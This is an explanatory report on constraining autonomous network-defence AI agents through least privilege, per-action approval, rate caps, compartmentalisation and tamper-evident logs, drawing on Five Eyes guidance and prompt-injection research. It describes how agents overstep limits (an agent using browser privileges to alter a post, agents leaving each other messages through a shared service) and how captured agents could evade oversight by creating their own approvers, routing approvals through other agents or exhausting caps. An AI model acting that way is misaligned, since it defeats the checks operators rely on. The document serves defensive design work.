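### Reach across organisations

An agent's reach may extend beyond the organisation that runs it. This matters for the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the American top-secret network, which connects roughly 600 organisations. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been modernising JWICS since 2021, and Breaking Defense's *DIA 'almost done' with JWICS tech refresh goal to enhance network resiliency* reports that the agency expects later updates to include AI assistance.

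A captured agent couldn't necessarily disable all 600 organisations, because a connection to an organisation doesn't give the agent permission to change its systems. An agent with authority only over its own agency's computers couldn't isolate those of another. It could still disrupt other agencies if they relied on a database or service that its own agency hosted, much as hospitals relied on Stryker. An agent that controlled something all the organisations shared, such as a login service or the equipment that carries traffic between them, could affect far more. The operator of an agent on such a network should list the shared services the agent can change and find out who depends on each.

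Suppliers can create similar links between organisations that don't share a network. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) described how a group it calls Storm-0940 used an AI agent system to speed up an attack involving ConnectWise, a company whose software IT firms use to manage their clients' computers. The attack led to the misuse of application credentials, which software uses to log in, across Microsoft 365 environments. The AI was helping the attackers in this case, but a captured defensive agent could also give attackers access to many organisations. If a contractor ran one agent for 20 government departments and gave it credentials for all of them, whoever captured it could reach all 20, even though each department might have calculated N from its own computers alone.

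An organisation that limits its own agent carefully is also exposed to the agents of others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 600 connected organisations ran one agent with a 0.1 percent chance of capture each year. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one agent would be captured in a year would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

If many of the organisations used the same model, their chances of capture wouldn't be independent. A year with no captures would be more likely than this figure suggests, but a single successful attack could capture many agents at once.

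## Scoping the agent's authority, action by action

An operator decides what its agent may do, on which systems, how often and for how long, though it can't control whether somebody tries to capture the agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for two principles that can guide those limits. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, an online commentary, calls complete mediation the core of access control today.

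In the accounts-office example, least privilege would let the agent isolate the accounts computer but not the payroll server. Complete mediation would check every command against that limit. Without it, the system might check permissions only when the agent logged in, and an agent that passed that check could later disconnect the payroll server.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a playbook, because an operator can list a playbook's actions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once, so nobody can list the access it needs. It adds that agents typically get the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it. An operator that wants narrower access has to decide which actions to withhold, even though the agent might later have a good use for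 them.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The most authoritative advice on this is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries released at the start of May 2026. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups, which NSA (2026) summarises. Privilege risks arise because a single compromise does more damage when an agent has too much access. Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, and behaviour risks from an agent that games its goal, deceives people or develops unexpected abilities. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems. Accountability risks arise because people struggle to trace what an agent did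 and why. Scoping addresses privilege risks directly. It also limits the damage from bad behaviour, but doesn't make such behaviour less common.

The agencies' main recommendations are to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. CISA (2026) repeated the warning about broad access when it announced the guidance.

This is hard to reconcile with the Army's plans for Project Griffin, which would isolate computers on a military network. Even an agent that only read logs there would be handling sensitive data. But the same document recommends that several agents agree on high-stakes actions and a person approve them, a control that would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks. Supporters and opponents of autonomous response can therefore both cite the guidance.

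The two parts fit together better if an action's risk also depends on the limits around it. The same command is low-risk when it isolates one laptop but not when it isolates 400 computers a minute. The agencies also tell organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is more useful to an operator than a single rating for the whole agent.

### Giving the agent an identity and checking what it does

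An operator can't limit an agent that it can't tell apart from a person. Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever receives authorisation in a computer system a "principal", and treat it as the unit of accountability. If an agent uses an analyst's login to disconnect a server, the records attribute the action to her, and nobody can cut the agent off without locking her out too. People lend agents their logins anyway, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of approved agents, so that services can refuse any agent or key that isn't listed.

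The agent's credentials should also expire quickly. NIST warns that organisations often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a defensive agent reads both. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that, for high-impact actions, the system issue them only when the agent needs them.

Short-lived credentials help least against a fast attacker. In the invented ministry, someone who stole a 15-minute credential for wiping computers could still wipe 6,000 of them, at 400 a minute. Some newer tokens work only with a secret key that the rightful holder keeps, so a copied token is useless by itself. Neither measure stops an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection, because the agent will keep receiving fresh credentials as part of its normal work.

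The next step is to check each action at a policy enforcement point. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account-management functions. Checking every request could have caught the change.

Instructing a model not to use certain tools is less reliable than blocking its access to them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models that could see tools they had no authority to use, and they made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5 to 68.5 percent. When the instructions listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest, up to 37 percent of adversarial attempts still succeeded. The rate of unauthorised calls fell to zero when a proxy, a program that relays requests between the model and its tools,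 hid the forbidden tools and checked each call again.

A working proxy should produce zero, since it refuses those calls. The result doesn't show that the models used their permitted tools well. The test also assumed that no attacker had stolen the key used to sign identity tokens or tampered with the list of tools, and it didn't cover an agent that hands its task to another agent with broader permissions.

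Training could still make enforcement easier. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and proposes training them to tolerate temporary failures and treat extra privilege as a last resort. Such training might have discouraged the OpenAI agent that used its browser's privileges to change the time on a post, but it would not protect against stolen credentials.

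An agent also must not be able to change its own permissions. The ban has to cover indirect methods, such as creating a more powerful account, joining a group with extra rights, editing the policy or starting a helper agent with broader access. The Five Eyes agencies want any delegation to carry an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Progent, a research system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), keeps permissions flexible by letting a language model draft changes to the rules. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether a change would expand the agent's privileges, and any expansion needs approval.

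With those limits in place, the operator can widen the agent's authority one action at a time. The agent might first recommend that an analyst isolate a laptop, then isolate laptops itself with an analyst's approval, and later isolate them without approval in one office. The agencies advise taking back autonomy after failures.

An agent that performs well on one network may not perform well on another. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, discusses defensive agents that learn by trial and error in simulated attacks. These agents are good at choosing containment actions and adjusting firewall rules under time pressure, but they struggle with unfamiliar networks. Agents built on language models have more general knowledge and may adapt better, but an operator would still need evidence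 that they work on its own network before giving them more authority.

### Research systems that enforce permissions

An agent's authority depends on more than which tools it may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, sets out five levels at which least privilege can apply. For a command that isolates computers, these would cover whether the agent can see the command, whether the current step of the investigation needs it, which computer the agent may name, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent inherits.

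An agent's permissions need to limit which computers it can act on, as well as which tools it can use. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money, where a list of permitted tools alone would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Similarly, an agent with permission to isolate "computers" could isolate all 12 of the ministry's domain controllers. ToolFence has a separate language model write limits for each sensitive detail of a tool call before the agent reads anything untrusted, so hostile text can't influence the limits.

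*AgentCap* (2026) also checks where each detail of an action came from. Its rules can allow a payment the user asked for but refuse one whose recipient came from a document the agent had read. Each permission is a token for a particular capability, much as in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, and a gateway checks the token before passing on the command.

This approach is harder to apply to network defence. A bank customer knows whom she wants to pay, but a security team often doesn't know which computer to isolate until the agent has read the logs. If the rules rejected every target that came from a log, the agent could never respond to an attack. AgentCap partly solves this by letting whoever writes its rules trust selected fields that an application controls and distrust free text. The ministry could trust the device number that its own security software records, but not a user name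 that somebody typed. An intruder could still get a healthy server isolated by attacking it noisily, because the device number in the alert would be genuine.

*ActGov* (2026) combines a boundary for each task with rules about the circumstances of each command. The table compares it with four other systems. The last column shows how each design would apply to network defence, though most were built for other purposes.

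| System | What it checks | Remaining weakness for a defensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool names and details against fixed rules | A permitted command can still be the wrong one |
| *ToolFence* | Each sensitive detail against limits written beforehand | Nobody may know the right target beforehand |
| *AgentCap* | Tokens, the source of each detail, and combinations of actions | Somebody has to think of the harmful combinations |
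| *ActGov* | A boundary for the task, then security rules | A language model supplies some of the facts that the rules use, and may get them wrong |
| FIDES | Labels that track how secret and how trustworthy data is | Much of the evidence comes from the attacker |

These systems would stop many of the attacks that worked on unprotected models, but comparing their reported success rates would be misleading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them. It recommends measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. False refusals matter more in network defence than in most office work, because a wrongly refused command may leave an intruder connected.

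Somebody also has to write the rules, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* concludes that existing work doesn't solve this problem. Software can enforce "never isolate an identity server" perfectly, but it can't detect that the ministry forgot to list one of its identity servers.

NIST is trying to turn the established parts of this work into practical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One possible test case is an agent that analyses security information and either recommends or takes action. They asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, a problem the researchers also face.

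The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By November, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had published a summary of them and was still taking comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI). The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. Until that guide is out, a government buying a defensive agent can require established standards for logins and tokens, but it will have to write its own rules for what the agent may do.

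### Which actions the agent may take alone

The Five Eyes agencies leave each organisation to sort its agent's actions. The invented ministry might sort six common actions as follows. "Never" means that the agent's account lacks the permission, though people can still take the action.

| Action | Agent's authority | Harm if the agent is wrong or captured | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Alone | Nothing stops working, but a spy could learn how the network is laid out and defended | No, once someone has copied them |
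| Isolate a laptop | Alone, up to a cap | One person loses network access | Yes, usually quickly |
| Disable an account | With approval | Someone can't work, or software that uses the account stops | Yes, if an administrator can still log in |
| Change a firewall rule | With approval | A building goes offline, or an intruder gets in | They can restore the rule, but not recover stolen data |
| Isolate an identity server | Never | Thousands of people may be unable to log in, including those who would fix it | Yes, but perhaps slowly |
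| Wipe devices | Never | People lose their data and can't work | Only from backups |

Reading logs is higher in the table than reversibility alone would put it, because an agent that needed approval for every search would be of little use, and an analyst would soon approve the searches without checking them. But nobody can take back a copied secret, so the ministry would do better to limit how much the agent can read at once and where it can send the results.

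Refusing to let the agent wipe devices weakens the defence very little. Once the agent has isolated a laptop, the intruder can't use it to reach other machines, and a person can decide in the morning whether to wipe it. This rule is stricter than the agencies' advice, which would allow an agent to carry out a high-impact action with human approval. The stricter rule is worthwhile because a permission the agent doesn't hold can't be misused through a careless approval.

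Whether to let the agent isolate an identity server is harder to decide, because delay is especially harmful when an intruder controls one. But the ministry has only 12 of these servers, and the agent can phone the administrator on duty. An organisation without night staff might reasonably let the agent isolate a server with approval from someone at home.

Some of the other rows could be divided further. Isolating the accounts-office machine won't stop an intruder who knows the password, because a stolen account works from any computer. So the ministry could let its agent disable ordinary staff accounts without approval, but require approval for accounts that belong to administrators or software. It could also let the agent block a single outside address for an hour without approval, if the block expires automatically, but require approval for any rule that opens a connection.

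### Choosing a cap

Without a cap, a captured agent in the invented ministry could isolate 12,000 computers in half an hour. If the enforcement point limited it to 20 devices an hour, spread evenly, it could isolate only

20 × 0.5 = 10 devices.

The same cap would seriously hamper the agent in a real attack. If an intruder reached 300 computers in an hour, the agent could isolate only 20 of them, leaving the other 280 connected to the network. The intruder might also use up the allowance by first setting off alarms on 20 unimportant laptops.

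Raising the cap to 300 devices an hour would in principle let the agent keep up with the intrusion, but it would also let anyone who captured the agent isolate 150 computers in half an hour. The ministry might accept that risk for laptops that staff can reconnect quickly, but the risk would be too great if the agent were wiping devices.

The ministry could also keep the lower cap and let a person raise it for a particular incident. After isolating 20 laptops, the agent would show the evidence to the analyst on duty, who could allow it to isolate up to 280 more in the affected offices over the next hour. The analyst would make one careful decision instead of rushing through 280 approvals, and a captured agent would have to persuade a person before it could isolate more than 20 laptops.

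A poorly specified cap can fail to limit the agent. If the allowance resets every hour but the agent may use it all at once, a captured agent can isolate 40 computers in two minutes, 20 just before the reset and 20 just after. The enforcement point also has to count devices rather than commands, and count them across all agents, because ten copies of an agent with separate caps could isolate 200 devices an hour.

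A cap doesn't protect important machines, either. An agent limited to ten devices in half an hour could still act on ten of the 12 domain controllers, or on the computers of the people trying to stop it. The ministry needs a list of machines that are off limits to the agent as well as a cap on how many it acts on.

### Approval by a second administrator

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that allows for human judgement before access is granted. They also recommended, where feasible, mechanisms that need two keys to unlock. After the Stryker attack, CISA applied both ideas to device management software. It urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account for wipes and for sensitive changes to applications, scripts, configurations and administrators' roles. It also told them to give each role only the permissions needed for daily work, and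 to require phishing-resistant login.

Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how approval works for a device wipe in Intune. One administrator requests the wipe and gives a reason. An administrator with a different account, who belongs to an approved group, accepts or rejects the request. If that administrator accepts, the first one still has to confirm before the wipe begins.

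Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and a request that nobody deals with expires after three days. That is adequate for wiping a lost laptop but too slow for stopping an intruder unless someone also calls an approver. The only device actions Intune can hold for approval are wipe, retire and delete, so an operator that wanted approval before an agent isolated a server would have to set that up elsewhere.

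Two approvals give little protection if one intruder controls both accounts. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, a blog post from the software company Recast, notes that a Global Administrator can create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve their own request. NSB Cyber's *Lessons from the Stryker Incident and Microsoft 365 Recommendations* also reports that the default settings allow this. Yet Reinhard claims that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attackers completely. Since the attackers had reportedly created their own Global Administrator account, the rule might only have slowed them down and given defenders another chance to notice.

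Some invented numbers show how much the independence of the accounts matters. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of compromising each of two accounts in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of compromising both is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent.

If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of compromising each of two accounts, and the two compromises are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.04 percent. If compromising the first account gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of getting the second, the chance of compromising both rises to 1 percent, which is 25 times as high. The agent should therefore be unable to create or control an approver's account, and the approver should log in from a computer that the agent can't change.

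Another difficulty is that defensive agents usually log in as programs. In April, Reinhard reported that Intune's approval rule covered only commands from human users, so a program with the right permissions could wipe devices without a second administrator's approval. Patch My PC, which sells software that automates updates, reports that Microsoft later changed this. Microsoft now lets administrators exempt a particular program if a second administrator agrees. An operator that exempted its agent because approvals kept interrupting automated work would remove the second administrator's check where it is most important.

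### When approval becomes a formality

A person asked to approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner taps "approve". An agent that asks too often can unintentionally have the same effect.

NIST makes this comparison without measuring how quickly people stop paying attention, but the effect could be large. Suppose an analyst refuses 90 percent of the harmful requests she reads carefully. With five requests a day, she can read them all. If she gets 300, has time to read one in ten, and approves the others unread, she will refuse only 9 percent of the harmful ones. An operator can measure how often its own analysts refuse requests they should refuse by occasionally inserting harmless test requests, which the enforcement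 point would block whatever the analyst decided.

Even an approver who reads every request can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over other evidence. The approver often sees only the agent's account of what happened. If hostile text in the logs has distorted that account, as it often did in Pandey and Bhujang's test, an approver who relies on it is accepting the attacker's version of events. The request should include the original log entries, and the approver should be able to look up the computer's history without going through the agent.

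A captured agent might also use the approval system to attack the approver. NIST notes that a common protocol for connecting agents to tools lets them ask people for more information, which could include passwords. Approvers should know that a genuine request will never ask for a password.

Fewer, broader approvals would reduce fatigue. NIST mentions work on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. Raising the cap for one incident is an approval of this kind. But a plan needs tight limits, because approving "contain the intrusion" lets the agent do almost anything.

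### Relaxing approval in wartime

The Army's planned "risk continuum" could relax approval requirements in wartime. Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that a series of attacks during a conflict might justify "a different risk appetite" from peacetime, according to Breaking Defense. This is reasonable, because a ten-minute delay may matter far more when an enemy is disabling military networks than on an ordinary night. Approvers may also be overwhelmed or unable to log in.

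But if a wave of alerts could switch the agent into a less restricted mode, an attacker could set off alerts to cause the switch. A commander with information from outside the network should therefore decide when to loosen the restrictions. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

War also doesn't make every action more urgent. The Army could raise the cap on isolating laptops from 20 to 300 an hour but keep the ban on wiping them, because wiping an isolated laptop can wait, even in wartime. It could also have the extra authority expire after a day unless the commander renewed it, so that the agent doesn't keep it long after the emergency ends.

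### Scope creep and harmful combinations

Permissions tend to accumulate. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that gets broad access to financial systems, email and contracts when an organisation deploys it. Nobody reviews the access afterwards, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

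Scope creep on a defensive agent could start with a sensible decision. During a crisis, the ministry lets its agent change firewall rules so that staff can sleep. When the crisis ends, another team depends on the agent's changes, and nobody wants to break anything by removing the permission. A year later the agent has six such permissions, each added for a good reason at the time. Putting an expiry date on every permission would make somebody justify keeping it, rather than relying on somebody to remember that it exists and remove it.

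Reviewing permissions one at a time also misses what they can do together. An agent with 6 permissions has 15 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190, not counting longer sequences. Most pairs are harmless, but an agent that can read logs and open a firewall connection could send a map of the network's defences to an outsider. One that can disable accounts and isolate laptops could lock out the administrators and then disconnect the analysts, which would give it more time to act. The ministry's rules allow the agent to isolate 20 laptops an hour on its own, which could be enough to disconnect a whole shift in the security operations centre.

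*AgentCap* can block an action that would complete a forbidden combination within the same session. In the ministry, an agent that had searched the security logs could not open an outgoing connection until a new session began. An attacker might get around this by waiting for the next session, or by having one agent read the logs and another open the connection.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines permissions spread across several agents before anyone switches them on, to find combinations that call for an approval step or a redesign. The analysis can only be as good as the record of what each agent is allowed to do. If the record omits the firewall permission from that bad week, the analysis won't find the dangerous pair.

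## Separating agents, networks and logs

Compartmentalization means separating agents by function, network or credential so that an attacker who captures one part doesn't gain access to the rest. The hypothetical ministry, for example, could let one agent read security logs and another open firewall connections, because it is dangerous for one agent to have both permissions. An operator can also keep agents from accessing the records of their own actions.

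### One agent reads, another acts

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". In the accounts-office example, the reader would search the server logs and report what it found. The orchestrator would decide whether to isolate the computer, and the actuator would send the command. Only the reader would see the intruder's raw text, and it could not isolate anything.

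Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a two-agent version of this idea for the security company Trend Micro. Their agents summarised emails, and the attacks were emails with hidden instructions to send an unauthorised message. All 649 attacks had worked against a single agent. When one agent read the emails and only the other could send messages, 2 of the 649 succeeded. None succeeded when the reading agent also had to put its report into fixed fields, such as sender and subject. With fixed fields but no second agent, 92 succeeded.

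Those attacks had fooled one agent, but they weren't written to get past two. Hostile content still reached the reader's report in 63.7 percent of cases. The second agent didn't act on it, but might if the attack were more carefully designed.

This kind of separation also protects email better than it protects a network. An assistant summarising emails has no reason to write to a stranger, whereas isolating computers is part of a defensive agent's job. An intruder who fools the reading agent doesn't have to get a command past it. A false report that a healthy server is attacking its neighbours, or that nothing happened, could be enough. Separating agents by function makes it harder for an outsider to give orders to the agent that acts, but does much less to stop an outsider from deceiving it.

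A research system called CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, a planning model receives only the trusted request and writes the plan. A second model reads untrusted material but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against security rules. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several agents working together, where hostile text in a tool's output still can't change an agent's plan.

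But a defender rarely knows the whole plan in advance, because what to search next depends on what the logs contain. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems that plan first can struggle with long tasks of this kind. In its alternative design, an exploring agent reads the untrusted material and can send a short hint at each step to a safe agent, which acts. The explorer can see what the safe agent has already done, so the hint needs to include only what is missing. In tests on software repair and office-style tasks, the design prevented prompt injection and remained useful.

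Its security depends on the assumption that attackers need long texts to override the newest models. That may be true of orders a model would normally refuse, but a defensive agent would often have good reason to follow a hint like "Isolate server 12", which is only 17 characters long.

None of these designs helps much if one person can instruct every agent. The malicious employee who asked an update agent to clean up the firewall logs could ask a separate log-management agent to do the same, unless the ministry had barred that employee from instructing it.

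### Separating the model from the controls

A program that isn't an AI agent can carry out the actions a model proposes. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes running the model in a process that can't open files, run commands or use its tools directly. The model can only submit actions to a separate program, which checks them and carries out those that pass. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier look for signs of attack in others, and a different language model judges some of the uncertain ones. If that model can't decide, the program asks a person.

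Fokou, an independent researcher, tested the checks by sending 280 harmful actions straight to the checking program, as if an attacker already had full control of the model. With the default settings, the program blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

This kind of separation can limit all three routes to capture because the checks apply to an action whatever the reason behind it. If the rules forbid the agent to delete logs, it can't delete them, whether the attempt was prompted by a hostile email, an aim of its own or a dishonest employee.

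The test results probably overstate how well the system works. Fokou added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the 98.9 percent success rate partly reflects how well the rules fit these attacks. The system wrongly refused none of the 50 legitimate actions tested, but its true rate of wrongful refusals could still be about 6 percent. At that rate, if an agent took 1,000 legitimate actions a day, the system would refuse about 60 of them.

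A bigger problem for network defence is that the language model that checks actions is given the proposed action but not the investigation behind it. Fokou designed it this way to make it harder to manipulate. But without a record of what happened on the accounts computer, it can't assess whether isolating that computer is right. Giving it the logs would help, but would also expose it to the intruder's text. A compromise would be to give it only facts that are hard to fake, such as whether the computer is on the list of machines the agent must never isolate.

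The system also doesn't inspect the contents of scripts it allows to run, and it can't undo effects on outside systems, such as a sent email. It relies on other controls to limit large numbers of individually legitimate actions. A captured agent could isolate 300 laptops one at a time and pass every check, so the ministry would still need a cap on how many laptops an agent can isolate.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much each layer of a similar design contributes. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate judges it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval covers one exact file and works only once. In an early version, an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and swap in a harmful one before it ran.

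The table shows what happened to 117 harmful commands, many of them disguised to get past the rules, and to 54 legitimate tasks.

| Protection | Harmful commands allowed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Jing assumed the agent would approve its own request when the gate required a person's approval, so a careful human approver should lower these rates.

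The drop from 30.8 to 7.7 percent came from ordinary operating-system restrictions on what a program can do to the computer it runs on. That improvement may not carry over to a defensive agent, which could do most of its damage by sending permitted commands to other computers. Even on one computer, the sandbox failed to stop a test command from deleting a file outside the permitted area, because the file was on a different disk volume.

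Jing also cites a warning that agents barred from approving their own requests can get around the ban by routing the requests through each other. If the orchestrator can persuade a second agent to approve its requests, the second approval gives the ministry no independent check. Approval should come from a person or a fixed rule that the agents can't influence.

### Dividing the network

Separating functions makes a command harder to misuse, and dividing the network limits how many machines the command can reach. The ministry's single agent could affect 400 devices a minute, and so 12,000 of the 40,000 devices before staff stopped it.

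If the ministry split its network into eight compartments of 5,000 devices, each with its own agent, one captured agent could affect at most 5,000 devices, rather than the 12,000 that a single agent for the whole network could affect in half an hour. It would take 12.5 minutes to affect all 5,000. But if all eight agents ran the same model and failed together, they could affect all 40,000 devices in the same 12.5 minutes.

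The ministry can avoid this by dividing the speed as well as the devices. The table shows the ceilings after 30 minutes, before the ministry applies any stricter cap.

| Arrangement | One agent captured | All agents captured |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent, 400 devices a minute | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Eight agents, 400 a minute each | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Eight agents, 50 a minute each | 1,500 | 12,000 |

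At 50 devices a minute, each agent could still work ten times as fast as the intruder in the earlier example, who reached 300 computers in an hour. Dividing the speed would therefore weaken the defence only slightly.

Eight agents also give an attacker eight targets. If each had a 1 percent chance of capture in a year, the expected loss at the full speed of 400 a minute would be

8 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 400 devices a year,

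compared with 0.01 × 12,000 = 120 for the single agent. At 50 a minute, the expected loss would be 120 again. Dividing the network this way wouldn't reduce the average loss, but it would make a very large loss less likely if the agents didn't all fail together. A ministry that lost 1,500 computers could recover with help from seven working compartments. Each agent would also read only part of the ministry's logs, so its chance of meeting hostile text might be below that of the single agent.

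These ceilings assume that the compartments are separate. If all eight relied on the same 12 login servers and any agent could isolate those servers, capturing one agent could still stop people logging in across the ministry. In the customer-support example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation has separated them poorly. Agents can also communicate through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did in July by leaving messages in a software package service.

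Military networks are already divided by level of secrecy. Fokou draws on the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for protecting classified information, summarised as "no read up, no write down". A program on an unclassified network can't read secret files, and a program that handles secret files can't write to the unclassified network. An agent on the secret network could therefore read unclassified threat reports but couldn't send anything back.

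Those rules help keep a captured agent from leaking secrets, but they don't prevent its capture. An unclassified threat report could contain a prompt injection, and the rules would let the agent read it. The operator could reduce this risk by allowing only fixed fields, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, to cross, and not free text.

### Separate credentials

Dividing the network achieves little if one credential works in every compartment. Someone who stole it from the accounts-office agent could log in to the other compartments without having to deceive another model. If each compartment had its own credential, the thief could log in to only that agent's compartment. A contractor that ran agents for 20 government departments would need 20 sets of credentials, and no single administrator account should be able to retrieve them all.

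The agents that read and the agents that act should also have different credentials. If the reading agent's credential can only search logs, stealing it doesn't give anyone the power to isolate a computer. Separate credentials help most against theft and against agents that look for passwords to systems outside their task. Like short-lived credentials, they don't stop prompt injection or prevent a misaligned agent from misusing the access it has.

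### Logs that the agent can't change

Keeping agents from changing the logs makes capture harder to hide, but doesn't prevent it. In the ministry, every minute staff save in finding and stopping a captured agent could spare up to 400 computers.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that systems hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In the hypothetical case of the update agent, a reviewer could have stopped the employee's request to clean up the firewall logs.

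The tool that carries out an action should record it. A captured agent could put a false explanation in the service tickets that Project Griffin's IRON is supposed to keep. If Microsoft Defender separately recorded which computer it had isolated and when, investigators could check each ticket against that record.

Fokou stores the records in a hash chain, where each entry includes a fingerprint based on the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match, so investigators can detect the tampering. However, they can't use the chain to check whether an entry was true when the system wrote it.

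His agent also can't read its own records, which makes it harder for a captured agent to learn what its supervisors have noticed. This restriction is difficult to apply to a defensive agent, because its job is to read logs. The ministry could let it search all logs except the records of its own actions, and have a person or an agent in another compartment review those.

Records can also disappear without an attack. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, about 10 percent of the entries vanished. With eight programs, one for each of the ministry's compartments, the loss was 31 percent. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write. An operator should test its logs under a heavy load, because many agents are likely to be writing at once during an attack, when the logs matter most.

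Separation makes investigations harder too. If one agent reads, another decides and a third acts, investigators have to piece together three sets of records to find out why a server went offline. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that fragmented logs can hide how a group of agents reached a decision, and they recommend a unified audit log of the exchanges between agents. The ministry could give each incident a number and require every agent and tool to include that number in its records.

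### Advising a power station without commanding it

The argument for separation is strongest in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches, because a bad command there can damage machinery or injure people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with help from seven other agencies, gives official advice on using AI in these systems.

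The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges a site's equipment in levels. Level 0 has the sensors and motors, Level 1 the controllers that run them, and Levels 2 and 3 the systems that supervise the site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network. Language models usually belong on the business network, where they can work on data the plant has sent out.

The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no lasting connection into the plant, and use one-way transfers where data has to reach the business network. The strongest form of one-way transfer is a data diode, whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction. An agent on the receiving side couldn't send a command back through it, whether the agent was misaligned, had been taken over or was following a dishonest employee's orders.

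In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The system needs sensor readings and maintenance records but not permission to stop the generator, because engineers have a month to inspect the machine and schedule repairs. A wrong forecast may lead the company to replace a part too early. If the system could also stop the generator, the same error might cut off the power immediately.

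Plants already use fixed automation and safety systems for emergencies that call for a response within a second, so these emergencies aren't a good reason to give a language model control. The agencies warn that AI may not meet strict timing requirements. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can make up facts. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual control.

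The case for letting an agent act is strongest when an attack spreads from the business network towards the plant over several minutes. The operator could let the agent close the remote-access connection that outside engineers use, but not reopen it or send anything through it. The agent wouldn't need to control a turbine, which would keep running under its normal controls. The main risk is that a captured agent could shut out engineers during a fault, so staff on site would need a way to reopen the connection by hand.

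The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But they don't rule out AI control entirely, and their examples of AI on business networks include autonomous defence of both office and plant systems. An operator could therefore follow the guidance and still give an agent more power than it needs.

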